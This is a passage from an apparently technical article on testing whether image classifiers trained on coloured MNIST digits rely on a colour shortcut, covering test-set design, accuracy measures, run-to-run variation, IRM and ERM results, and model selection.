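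Nam and colleagues then swapped the two cues, training networks to name the colour with the digit as the misleading cue. These networks scored 99.97% on the uncorrelated set, almost the same as the 100.0% they reached when trained without the association. The researchers conclude that a cue harms a classifier only if it is easier to learn than the intended one, as colour is in this dataset.

### Drifted and new colours

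In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) made three colour-shifted versions of a ten-colour digit set. The first permutes the colours among the digits, the second gives each digit an arbitrary new colour, and the third adds a constant shift to every colour. They report how the network's neurons responded rather than its accuracy. Their novelty score measures how much a neuron's highest average response to any digit class falls after the shift. Their spuriousness score rises when a neuron responds to different digit classes than before.

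The permuted colours gave low novelty and high spuriousness, because the neurons still responded to the old colours, which now appeared on other digits. The arbitrary colours gave high novelty and medium spuriousness. One neuron tuned to dark yellow reached 83.6% of its original maximum response where that colour was still present, but only 23.4% with the arbitrary colours. Novelty and spuriousness were both very small for the drifted colours.

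High accuracy after a slight colour drift is weak evidence that a classifier uses shape. A colour-only classifier that matches each image to the nearest training colour will score 100% until the drift carries a colour more than halfway towards another. A slightly drifted set therefore tests whether the classifier tolerates small changes of shade, not whether it uses shape. A large drift has much the same effect as using new colours. The experimenter should also keep every colour within the range that the image format can store, because clipping at the limits would shift some colours less than others.

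New colours may resemble the training colours. Sarkar and colleagues found a neuron tuned to dark green that responded to blue digits in the arbitrary set, which they attributed to the similarity of the two colours. For such a network, a set of new colours works partly like a permuted set. If each digit has one new colour, a colour-only classifier gains ten points of accuracy for every digit whose new colour happens to lead it to the right answer. Drawing the new colours independently of the digit avoids this problem.

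Colour-equivariant networks are designed so that their internal features change predictably when the hue of the input changes. Researchers often test these networks on hues not seen in training. A hue is a position on the colour circle, given in degrees. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) paints each training digit in a random hue between 0° and 240°, then tests on new digits from that range and on others between 240° and 360°. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) trains on hues from 0° to 120° and tests on hues from 120° to 360°.

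The second of these tests is harder both because its test range is wider and because its test hues can be further from the training hues. Since 360° is the same hue as 0°, no test hue in the 2024 design is more than 60° from a training hue, while in the 2026 design the distance can reach 120°. In both designs, an average over the test range mixes hues close to the training hues with distant ones. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) avoids this by plotting accuracy against the size of the hue shift, with a network trained on greyscale inputs for comparison. Its colour-equivariant layers made networks more robust to such shifts on all the datasets in the paper.

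The 2024 design assigns training hues at random, so they give no information about the digit and the network has no colour shortcut to learn. A lower score on the unseen hues would show only that the network handles unfamiliar colours badly.

### Greyscale digits

The original MNIST images can serve unchanged as a greyscale test set. In *REPAIR*, Li and Vasconcelos (2019) trained a small convolutional network on digits coloured like the training digits of Kim and colleagues, then tested it on coloured digits and on the originals. They varied the scatter of the shades to change how well colour predicted the digit. When colour was most predictive, accuracy stayed high on the coloured digits but fell to nearly 10% on the grey ones. Li and Vasconcelos conclude that the network had learned nothing about digits. The test does not establish this, because the network had not been trained on grey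 digits, which could itself have lowered accuracy.

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of coloured digits and tested in both directions. Their high-capacity network was a ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, and their low-capacity one was a softmax regression, which only adds up weighted pixel values. The table gives mean accuracies over ten runs.

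| Network | Training digits | Coloured test digits | Ordinary grey test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-capacity | Coloured | 99.9% | 38.4% |
| High-capacity | Ordinary | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| Low-capacity | Coloured | 97.0% | 61.7% |
| Low-capacity | Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The high-capacity network trained on coloured digits lost more than 61 points when tested on grey ones, but a colour shortcut may not explain the whole loss. Its saturated training colours rarely included a stroke equally strong in red, green and blue, so grey strokes were also unfamiliar input. The 96.9% in the second row shows that the coloured digits are legible and that a network trained on grey can classify them, but not that the reverse transfer works equally well. For a grey-trained network, a coloured digit may closely resemble a dimmer grey one.

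The other figures also need careful interpretation. The 38.4% has a standard deviation of 12.8 points across the ten runs, so individual runs differed widely. After training on coloured digits, the low-capacity network did better than the high-capacity one on grey digits, although it classifies ordinary digits less accurately. It may have relied less on colour, or just reacted differently to unfamiliar input. Separating these explanations would require the grey-digit score of a network trained on the same colours without the association between colour and label.

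### Separating unfamiliar colours from a colour shortcut

Any palette shift both removes the familiar colour cue and presents the classifier with unfamiliar input. A low score on the shifted test set therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied on colour to tell the digits apart.

In *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023) trained a convolutional network on digits that were all green, so colour could not help it tell one digit from another. It scored 99% on green test digits but only 40% on digits randomly coloured red, green or blue. About a third of that test set was green and accounts for 33 of the 40 points. The other two thirds contributed seven points, which implies an accuracy of about 10% on red and blue digits, the same as guessing. On digits divided into a red, a green and a blue band, the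 network scored 21%.

The way colour images enter a network can explain this. A pure green digit has zeros in its red and blue channels. The first filters multiply their red and blue weights by those zeros, so the training data give no signal for adjusting these weights. A red digit then reaches the network only through weights that training has not fitted to digits.

The size of this effect also depends on the architecture. When Elavarthi and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, another way of rescaling the signals inside the network, accuracy rose from 40% to 56% on the randomly coloured digits and from 21% to 47% on the banded ones. The training digits were still all green, so neither network could have learned to tell digits apart by colour. One network can therefore do better than another on new colours without relying less on a colour shortcut.

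For comparison, Elavarthi and colleagues trained the same architecture on digits that were randomly coloured red, green or blue. This network scored 99% on test digits randomly coloured from the same palette and 97% on the banded ones. Red and blue digits were therefore not inherently harder to read, and the first network failed because it had not seen those colours.

A test for a colour shortcut needs a similar control. The experimenter trains a second network with the same architecture, digits and training palette as the network under test, but draws each colour independently of the digit. The experimenter then runs the same palette-shift test on both networks. Suppose the network under test scores 38% on grey digits. If the control scores 95%, the association between colour and digit in training caused most of the failure. If the control scores 45%, unfamiliar input is enough to explain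 nearly all of it.

Training the control network with random colours encourages it to ignore colour, which may also help it with colours it has not seen. The gap between the two networks therefore shows that the association did harm, but does not prove that the network under test makes its errors by following particular colours. A permuted or uncorrelated set tests that more directly.

Another remedy is to include the test condition in training. In a separate experiment on small photographs, Dagaev and colleagues put a short red or blue line in the corner of only 30% of the training images, so the classifier had already seen images without the line before it was tested on them. With digits, the experimenter could leave some of the training images grey, but this would also push the classifier towards learning shape and so change the problem under study.

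Two studies compare a test set that has familiar cues with one that has new cues. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, used only the digits 5, 6 and 9 and twelve artificial colours, each a list of 50 numbers instead of the usual three. Each digit had two colours in training and two others in the new-colour set. In a third evaluation set, which they call adversarial, they assigned the training colours to different digits. Their ordinary network had perfect accuracy on the familiar colours and was sometimes better than chance on the new ones, but it was always worse than chance on the reassigned ones.

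They also trained networks with a penalty on the statistical dependence between each network's features and the colour. The table compares two of these networks, which they picked by different criteria.

| Chosen for the best accuracy on | Familiar colours | New colours | Reassigned colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar colours | 100% | 79.77% | 34.31% |
| New colours | 96.01% | 96.39% | 95.93% |

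The first network classified 79.77% of digits correctly in new colours, but only 34.31% when a digit appeared in a colour used for a different digit in training. The second figure is close to chance, which is about 33% with three classes, but the accuracy on new colours shows that the network was not guessing. In this case, a test with new colours alone would have made the shortcut look much weaker than it was.

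The other study, by Hidayat, tested on backgrounds the network had never seen as well as on shuffled ones. With four backgrounds per digit, a single network scored 37.5% on shuffled backgrounds and 45.7% on unseen ones. Averaging eight networks raised these scores to 42.1% and 67.6%. The gain was 21.9 points on unseen backgrounds but less than five on shuffled ones, so most of the improvement on unseen backgrounds may have had little to do with weaker reliance on the shortcut. Hidayat notes that the unseen set both breaks the shortcut and introduces a new kind of background, and recommends basing conclusions about the shortcut mainly on the shuffled set.

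### Choices in painting the digits

The test digits should come from MNIST's test split, so that no handwritten digit appears in both training and test. It also helps to use the same digits for the version with familiar colours and the version with shifted colours. Otherwise one version may contain more illegible digits, and part of the difference in accuracy will come from legibility rather than colour.

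The ten colours need to be clearly distinct. *Null-sampling* spread them as widely as possible over the available range, whereas Nam and colleagues drew theirs at random, which risks picking two that look alike. A small scatter of shades around each colour seems to matter little. When Nam and colleagues varied the standard deviation of this scatter from 0.005 to 0.05, the accuracy of their ordinary network on the uncorrelated set stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%.

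Colour can go on the stroke, the background or both. Galstyan and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from each pixel value before multiplying it by the colour, so both parts of the image carried colour information. The choice can change the results. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) compared several training methods on coloured strokes and coloured backgrounds, and found that one of them, PGI, did very well with strokes but was inconsistent across the two. Test images should be coloured in the same place as the training images, because moving the colour would add another shift.

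Brightness should be equal across colours, or it becomes a second shortcut. A common formula for converting colour to grey, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, turns a pure red of 255 into a grey of 76 and a pure green of 255 into a grey of 150. Red and green digits remain easy to tell apart after this conversion, so a greyscale test set made from them would still contain the training association. Using the original MNIST images avoids this, although their white strokes are brighter than most coloured ones. Rotating the hue can also change brightness, since the same formula turns pure yellow into 226 and pure blue into 29.

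Class balance affects both chance accuracy and how often each colour appears. MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones but only 892 fives, so a classifier that always answers 1 scores 11.35%. If digits of unequal frequency swap colours, some colours become more common than they were in training. Bahng and colleagues define the shift they study so that each colour is as common in the test data as in the training data. Hidayat balanced the digits by reducing every class to the size of the smallest.

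Each pairing of digit and colour also needs enough images. In a balanced test set with ten colours, the 892 fives allow 89 images per pairing, so the standard error of each pairing's accuracy is up to 5.3 points. Painting every digit in all ten colours produces ten times as many images but adds no new handwriting. If the pairings can't have equal numbers of images, the evaluator can score each pairing separately and average the results, as Nam and colleagues did for photographs of faces. In a similar calculation for ordinary photographs, Bahng and colleagues left out combinations with ten images or fewer.

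Finally, the experimenter should fix the random seed for the colours, or save the painted images, so that every classifier is tested on the same images. Training needs its own seeds, because two runs on the same data can give different scores. Hidayat used separate seeds for the data and the training, generating five datasets with four training runs on each. On shuffled backgrounds with eight per digit, averaging eight networks gave a gain of 17.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.4 to 26.8 points. A single training run on a single dataset could therefore have given a very different estimate.

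## Scoring a classifier and reading the score

After colouring the test sets, the evaluator runs the classifier on them and counts its correct answers for each combination of label and colour. The common measures all combine these counts, and each loses some information that another keeps.

### The common measures

Suppose that a test set contains *n*<sub>*y*,*z*</sub> images with label *y* and colour *z*, and that the classifier labels *k*<sub>*y*,*z*</sub> of them correctly. The accuracy for this cell is

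$$A_{y,z} = \frac{k_{y,z}}{n_{y,z}}$$

The two-colour recipe has four cells and the ten-colour design has a hundred. With ten classes, cell accuracies do not show which wrong answers the classifier gave. If a 7 is painted in the colour of the 3s, an answer of 3 suggests that the classifier followed colour, while an answer of 1 could come from the shape. The evaluator should therefore save the answers as well as the counts.

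Adding up the counts over all aligned cells, and separately over all conflicting ones, gives the two group accuracies:

$$A_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{aligned}} k_{y,z}}{\sum_{\text{aligned}} n_{y,z}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} k_{y,z}}{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} n_{y,z}}$$

The gap between accuracy on familiar digit-colour pairings and accuracy on conflicting ones is the most direct measure of how much the classifier depends on familiar pairings. A failure limited to a few pairings may barely change this gap. For example, a classifier that scores 95% on 89 of the 90 conflicting pairings and 0% on the last still averages 93.9% across them.

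Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the cell accuracies, would be 0% in that case. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes it as the standard measure of whether a model uses spurious correlations, and treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that it does. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also reports it as the main measure, alongside average accuracy, on datasets that include a five-class version of Colored MNIST.

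However, the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 95% in each of a hundred cells, and each cell has 100 test images. The worst cell will typically score about 89%, although no cell is harder than the others. *Out of Spuriousity* also reports minority-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group with the fewest training images. Because the training data determine that group in advance, its score does not have this bias.

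A low worst-group accuracy can also have causes other than colour. A classifier that gives every image the label 1 scores 0% on both groups with label 0. Before relying on the measure, an evaluator can check whether ordinary training produces unequal group accuracies. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) checks this using the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's group accuracies. On ImageNetBG, one of the benchmarks it examines, accuracy hardly differed between groups, so there was no real worst group to measure.

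The remaining measure in common use is the drop from in-distribution accuracy to colour-shifted accuracy. For a correlation shift that meets the conditions of the formula for Acc(*r*), the drop is

$$A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{shifted}} = (r_{\text{in}} - r_{\text{shifted}})\,(A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{conflicting}})$$

where the two values of *r* are the shares of aligned images in the two test sets. The drop therefore depends on the test sets as well as the classifier. A drop of 30 points means a gap of about 34 points between aligned and conflicting accuracy if *r* fell from 0.99 to 0.10, but a gap of about 86 points if it fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Dividing the drop by the change in *r* makes the two cases comparable.

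The table gives these measures for five hypothetical classifiers on data made with the two-colour recipe, including its 25% label noise. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on an equal mix of data from the two training environments.

| Classifier | Aligned | Conflicting | Worst group | In-distribution | Reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 10% | 75 |
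| Shape-only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Colour in reverse | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15% | 90% | −75 |

No single column separates all five classifiers. For example, a classifier that reads shape would ideally have a drop of zero, but a coin toss also has a drop of zero. Worst-group accuracy and the drop together separate all five.

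### Accuracy at many strengths of association

The evaluator can colour several test sets, each with a different share of aligned images, and plot accuracy against that share. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) made such plots in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* for networks trained with a penalty on differences in average loss between the training environments. Increasing the penalty's weight made the lines flatter, which means that accuracy depended less on colour. The line's height also matters, because guessing by coin toss gives a flat line at 50%.

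Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tested each network on 19 versions of the two-colour test set, with colour-flip probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They summarised the line by the average accuracy over the 19 sets and the gap between the best and worst accuracies. The table gives means over ten trials.

| Training | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst |
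|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 |
| IRM | 67.1% | 3.4 |
| ERM on uncoloured digits | 73.4% | 0.3 |

If accuracy is linear in *r*, the average is the accuracy at *r* = 0.5, where colour and label are independent, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between aligned and conflicting accuracy. A colour-only classifier would have an average of 50% and a gap of 90 points, almost exactly the result for ERM. Sampling error can push the measured gap slightly above 90 points.

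The gap has no sign, so it does not show whether a classifier does better on aligned or on conflicting images. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' comparison of IRM with two of its variants. One variant, IRM-Game, trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their predictions. At the usual test point, a flip probability of 0.9, IRM-Game was the most accurate of the three and IRM the least. Below 0.4 the order was reversed. IRM-Game's average, 65.7%, was lower than IRM's, and its gap, 8.8 points, was larger.

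Both lines are straight, and IRM-Game's is steeper than IRM's and lower in the middle, so its accuracy can be higher at the reversed end only if it rises towards that end. IRM-Game therefore seems to have used colour slightly in reverse, which raised its score on the usual test. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that a single test environment can give "a false sense of invariance".

### Sampling error and variation between runs

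Measured accuracy varies because the test set is a finite sample and because retraining the same network with another random seed gives a different classifier. For coloured digits, the variation between seeds is often much larger. Arjovsky and colleagues trained ten networks with IRM and reported a mean accuracy of 66.9% on the reversed test set, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the runs. With 10,000 test images, sampling alone would give a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so a larger test set would hardly reduce the spread.

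The standard error of the ten-run mean is 2.5/√10, or 0.8 points. The 95% interval for the mean, using the *t* distribution because there are so few runs, is about 65.1% to 68.7%. A single new run could easily fall anywhere between 62% and 72%. The ±2.5 is a standard deviation. Other papers give the standard error after the "±", and it is smaller for the same spread, so readers should check which one a paper uses.

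Accuracy under colour shift can vary widely between runs even when the runs hardly differ on familiar data. Krueger and colleagues report results for risk interpolation, which trains a network to do as well as possible in its worst training environment. Accuracy was 88.9 ± 0.3% in training but 22.3 ± 4.6% on the reversed set. Small differences in how much each run relies on colour have little effect on accuracy when the colour associations are close to those in training, but a large effect when they are reversed.

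An average can also hide runs that failed completely. A programmer who independently reimplemented the IRM experiment found training quite unstable, with results that depended on the random seed. When the IRM penalty had too much weight, the network gave the same output for every image, and accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments. With too little weight, the network behaved as if trained by ERM, with accuracy above 80% in training and about 10% on the reversed set. If eight runs score 70% and two collapse to 50%, the mean is 66%, a score that no run had. Publishing every run's score makes the failed runs visible.

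The ±2.5 also excludes any variation from the choice of training settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), all ten runs used the same settings for IRM, which came from a random search over 50 trials.

Comparisons between methods need the same care. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) tests modified versions of a training method that sends error signals back through fixed random connections. On digits with a reversed colour association, one version had higher mean accuracy than the original over eight seeds. The gains were not statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons. The paper therefore claims greater stability between seeds, but not higher accuracy.

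For the drop, the evaluator should subtract the two accuracies within each run and then average the differences, because the accuracies of a run may be correlated. Painting the same *n* digits in familiar and in shifted colours also reduces the sampling error. If *b* digits are correct only in familiar colours and *d* only in shifted ones, the drop and its standard error are

$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+d-\frac{(b-d)^2}{n}\,}$$

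If a classifier is tested on the same 10,000 digits before and after a colour shift, and gets *b* = 500 of them right only before the shift and *d* = 100 right only after it, its accuracy drops by 4 points, with a standard error of 0.24 points. If the accuracies were 95% and 91% on two separate sets of 10,000 digits, the drop would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be 0.36 points.

### The 2019 results and their reference points

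Arjovsky and colleagues compared three kinds of network on the two-colour recipe: one trained with ERM, one with IRM, and one with ERM on images with the colour removed. The table gives their means and standard deviations over ten runs, followed by three hypothetical classifiers. The colour-only row comes from the recipe's probabilities and is not in their table.

| Classifier | Training environments | Reversed test set |
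|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Shape-only, with no misread digits | 75% | 75% |
| Colour-only | 85% | 10% |

ERM's 17.1% is far below the 50% that guessing would give. As in the ten-colour test with inverted colours, a score this low is strong evidence that the network uses colour, because colour is the only cue the experimenters reversed. A network that ignored colour and read shape badly would score between 50% and 75%.

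The greyscale network cannot use colour, so its 73.0% measures how well this type of network reads shape. Label noise halves the effect of misreadings on the score. If a classifier assigns a fraction *a* of digits to the correct half, and its errors are unrelated to the label flips, it scores 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*), or 0.25 + 0.5*a*. A score of 73.0% therefore corresponds to 96% of digits read correctly. If IRM's network used no colour, its 66.9% would correspond to only 84%, so the six-point gap between the two networks on the reversed set would be a twelve-point gap in reading accuracy.

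These reference points change with the recipe. On any test set with two colours and equally common labels, a colour-only classifier scores the share of aligned images, and a flawless shape-only classifier scores one minus the rate of label noise. The digits in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment* have clean labels, and colour matches the label for 85% of training images and 15% of test images, so the colour-only score is 15% and the shape-only score is close to 100%. An ordinarily trained network scored 82.8% on that reversed test set, well below the shape-only score. In the 2019 test, 82.8% would be above the shape-only score. The network scored 91.2% on grey digits, so colour was probably causing some of its errors on the reversed set.

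It helps readers if a paper states what a classifier using only the shortcut would score on its test. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) does this for digits with a planted marker, whose association with the label is reversed in the test. It uses AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only the marker would have an AUC of 0.15. The paper also measures in-distribution performance on a held-out 20% of each training environment, whereas the left-hand column of the 2019 results comes from the training environments themselves.

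### Splitting a score into colour, shape and guessing

The reversed score is easier to interpret together with in-distribution accuracy. As an illustration, suppose that a classifier makes each decision in one of three ways. It follows colour for a share *c* of images, follows shape without misreading it for a share *s*, and tosses a coin for the rest. If the choice between the three is independent of the image, its two accuracies are

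$$A_{\text{in}} = 0.85c + 0.75s + 0.5(1-c-s)$$

$$A_{\text{reversed}} = 0.10c + 0.75s + 0.5(1-c-s)$$

Only the colour term differs, so subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$c = \frac{A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{reversed}}}{0.75}$$

The reversed score then determines *s*:

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{reversed}} - 0.5 + 0.4c}{0.25}$$

For the data in *Shortcut Invariance*, where agreement falls from 90% to 10%, the divisor for *c* would be 0.8 instead of 0.75.

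For IRM, *c* is (0.708 − 0.669)/0.75, or about 0.05. The shape share *s* is about 0.76, which leaves 0.19 for the coin. The same calculation for all three networks gives:

| Training | Colour share | Shape share | Coin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| IRM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

A real network combines cues rather than choosing between them in this way, so the shares only describe a mixture that would produce the same two scores. The coin share need not mean guessing. For the greyscale network, it reflects misread digits. The colour share has a firmer basis because *c*, the drop divided by the change in *r*, equals the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy whether or not the classifier guesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) similarly reduces each image to two bits, one for shape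 and one for colour, and shows that the practical version of IRM can still learn a rule that depends on the colour bit. A colour share slightly above zero for IRM is therefore plausible.

The calculation gives ERM a negative coin share, which is impossible, because it uses ERM's 87.4% accuracy in the training environments. No classifier can exceed 85% on fresh images from those environments, but the network had seen the training images with their flipped labels and could memorise some of the noise. Using accuracy on held-out images would avoid the problem. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes suitable test data, with separate test environments at the two training flip probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, as well as at 0.9.

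Without that figure, the reversed score still limits what *c* can be. The shares cannot be negative, so setting first *s* and then the coin share to zero gives

$$\frac{0.5 - A_{\text{reversed}}}{0.4} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{0.75 - A_{\text{reversed}}}{0.65}$$

where the lower limit is zero if the score is above 50%. ERM's 17.1% implies a colour share between 0.82 and 0.89. A classifier with such a share would score between 79% and 84% on fresh images from the training environments, so memorisation may account for roughly 4 to 9 points of the 87.4%.

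Some of IRM's training accuracy could also come from memorising noise. The greyscale network, which had no colour to use, scored half a point lower on the test set than in training. If half a point of IRM's drop had the same cause, its drop due to colour would be 3.4 points instead of 3.9, and *c* would still be about 0.05.

The limits are far apart when the reversed score is close to 50%. At exactly 50%, *c* can be anything from 0 to 0.38. The classifier might be guessing on every image, like the collapsed networks in the reimplementation. Or it might follow colour for about 38% of images and shape for the other 62%, since 0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 75% is about 50%. In-distribution accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because the guessing classifier would score 50% on held-out familiar images and the mixed one about 79%.

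### Scores above the shape-only ceiling

In the 2019 test, sampling error on 10,000 images might raise a flawless shape-only classifier's score from 75% to about 76%. A clearly higher score means the classifier uses colour in reverse. Using reversed colour alone gives 90%, the best possible score on that set because colour is again the stronger cue. In a mixture like the one above, a classifier with a reversed score *A* above 75% must follow reversed colour on at least a fraction (*A* − 0.75)/0.15 of the images.

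Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) produced such scores deliberately in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. Their method first uses IRM's penalty to train a predictor that relies on shape. It then applies that predictor to unlabelled images from the test environment and uses the predictions as provisional labels to learn how colour relates to the label there.

Imperfect labels are good enough because the method estimates how often the shape predictor errs and can correct for it. On the reversed set, 90% of green images have label 1. A shape predictor that is right 75% of the time gives label 1 to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, of the green images. The correction recovers the true share, (0.70 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.90. It requires colour and shape to be independent once the label is known, which holds in this recipe.

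Over ten seeds, the method scored 70.6% on the reversed set before this adaptation and 88.1% after it. A network trained on labelled images from the reversed environment scored 89.9%. By the formula above, the adapted classifier must follow reversed colour for at least 87% of the images to score 88.1%. Eastwood and colleagues regard this as a success because they want the most accurate predictions in each new environment. The 70.6% is the relevant score for someone who wants to know whether a classifier ignores colour.

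The same difference in aims affects how a measure treats a shape-only classifier. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) reports how far each method's accuracy falls short of the best possible accuracy in each test environment, which allows for some environments being harder than others. On the 2019 reversed set, where the best possible accuracy is 90%, a flawless shape-only classifier would score 75% and so fall 15 points short by this measure.

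A training method can also favour reversed colour without seeing any test images. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, studied a method that updates a network mainly on the images with the highest loss. On coloured digits, the basic version scored 31.0% on the reversed set, only slightly better than the 29.9% for ERM. They then modified the method for this dataset by training one classifier for a few epochs, so that it relied on the easy cue, and freezing it. They trained a second classifier on the images that were hardest for the first.

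Huang and colleagues point out that this works well here because colour misleads the first classifier on the conflicting images, so the selected images resemble the reversed test set. The effect depends on how many images the method selects. When it trains on the two usual environments, 15% of the images conflict. Suppose these have the highest loss. If the method keeps the highest-loss 10%, all of them conflict, and the rule "green means label 1" is correct every time, while shape is correct for only 75%. The second classifier would then learn reversed colour. If the method keeps 30%, half of the selected images conflict, so colour doesn't help predict the label and shape is the best cue. Huang and colleagues searched settings from 10% to 50%, which includes both cases.

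Their published score is an average over three tests, each holding out a different environment (90%, 80% or 10% agreement), so it does not show which of the two happened. The modification raised this average from 51.9% to 70.8%, or from 59.0% to 72.9% when they selected models on data from the test distribution. An average of 72.9% could come from about 73% in every test, as expected from a classifier that reads shape, or from 90% on the reversed set and about 64% on each of the others.

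Huang and colleagues suggest testing classifiers on Colored MNIST at ten strengths of association between colour and label, five positive and the same five negative, and averaging the scores. A classifier that uses only colour then averages 50%, whether it follows the association or reverses it, while a flawless classifier that uses only shape averages 75%.

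## Choosing a model without spoiling the test

Researchers usually train many versions of a network and report the score of one. The versions differ in their hyperparameters, settings that researchers fix before training, such as the size of each update or the weight of IRM's penalty. They can also come from different points in training, because a program can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every few hundred steps. Choosing one version is called model selection. On coloured digits, the selection method can change the reported accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

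### How much depends on the choice

With IRM, the penalty weight matters most. The reimplementation described earlier behaved like ERM when the weight was too small and gave every image the same answer when it was too large, so reaching the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported requires a weight between these extremes.

ERM has no penalty to tune, but its other settings also affect its accuracy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software that tests training methods under the same conditions. The July 2020 version covers nine methods and seven datasets, including Colored MNIST. For each method and test environment, it trains 20 networks with randomly drawn settings. For ERM on digits, these are the learning rate, the number of images per update and the rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during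 training. In the reversed environment, the ERM network that did best on familiar colours scored 10.0%, while the one that did best on reversed colours scored 30.0%.

The point at which training stops can also matter. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, mainly studied medical data but also varied the two-colour recipe. In one test, both training environments had the same flip probability, so there were no differences between them for methods such as IRM to use. Some of these methods still beat ERM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best score on the validation set, the held-out images used for selection.

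### Three selection methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of choosing among the candidates. One is training-domain validation, in which the experimenter holds back 20% of the images from each training environment, pools them and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pool. This method assumes the test images will resemble the training images.

For each choice of settings, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains several networks, each time leaving out one training environment and measuring accuracy on it. It then picks the settings with the best average accuracy and retrains on all the training environments. The method assumes that the training and test environments are drawn from the same wider population.

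Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit each method to 20 accuracy checks on these images, one for each choice of settings. They also rule out early stopping, so every network trains for the same number of steps and only its final checkpoint is evaluated.

These limits are needed because the best score rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a method's scores on the reversed set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. On average, the best of 20 scores will be about 15 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 20 points above. Without the ban on early stopping, saving a checkpoint every 300 steps in runs of 5,000 steps would turn 20 networks into more than 300 candidates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another way to limit the leak: adding random noise to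 each accuracy before the researcher sees it.

On Colored MNIST, DomainBed divides the digits among three environments with flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. (An appendix lists 0.3 instead of 0.2, but the results tables use 0.2, as in the original recipe.) DomainBed tests on each environment in turn, after training the networks on the other two. The table gives mean accuracies over three repetitions of the whole procedure.

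| Selection method | Training | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.9 (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
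| Oracle | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

In the reversed environment, ERM and IRM are indistinguishable under the first two selection methods, but under oracle selection ERM reaches 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. By the limits derived earlier for a mixture of colour, shape and guessing, ERM still follows colour for between 50% and 69% of images, and IRM for at most 15%. The best oracle result among the other seven methods was 50.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

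### Why the usual methods choose networks that read colour

When the reversed environment is the test, colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled validation images and shape for 75%, as in training. Suppose a candidate follows colour for a share *c* of images and shape, without misreading it, for the rest. Its two accuracies are

$$A_{\text{validation}} = 0.85c + 0.75(1-c) = 0.75 + 0.10c$$

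$$A_{\text{reversed}} = 0.10c + 0.75(1-c) = 0.75 - 0.65c$$

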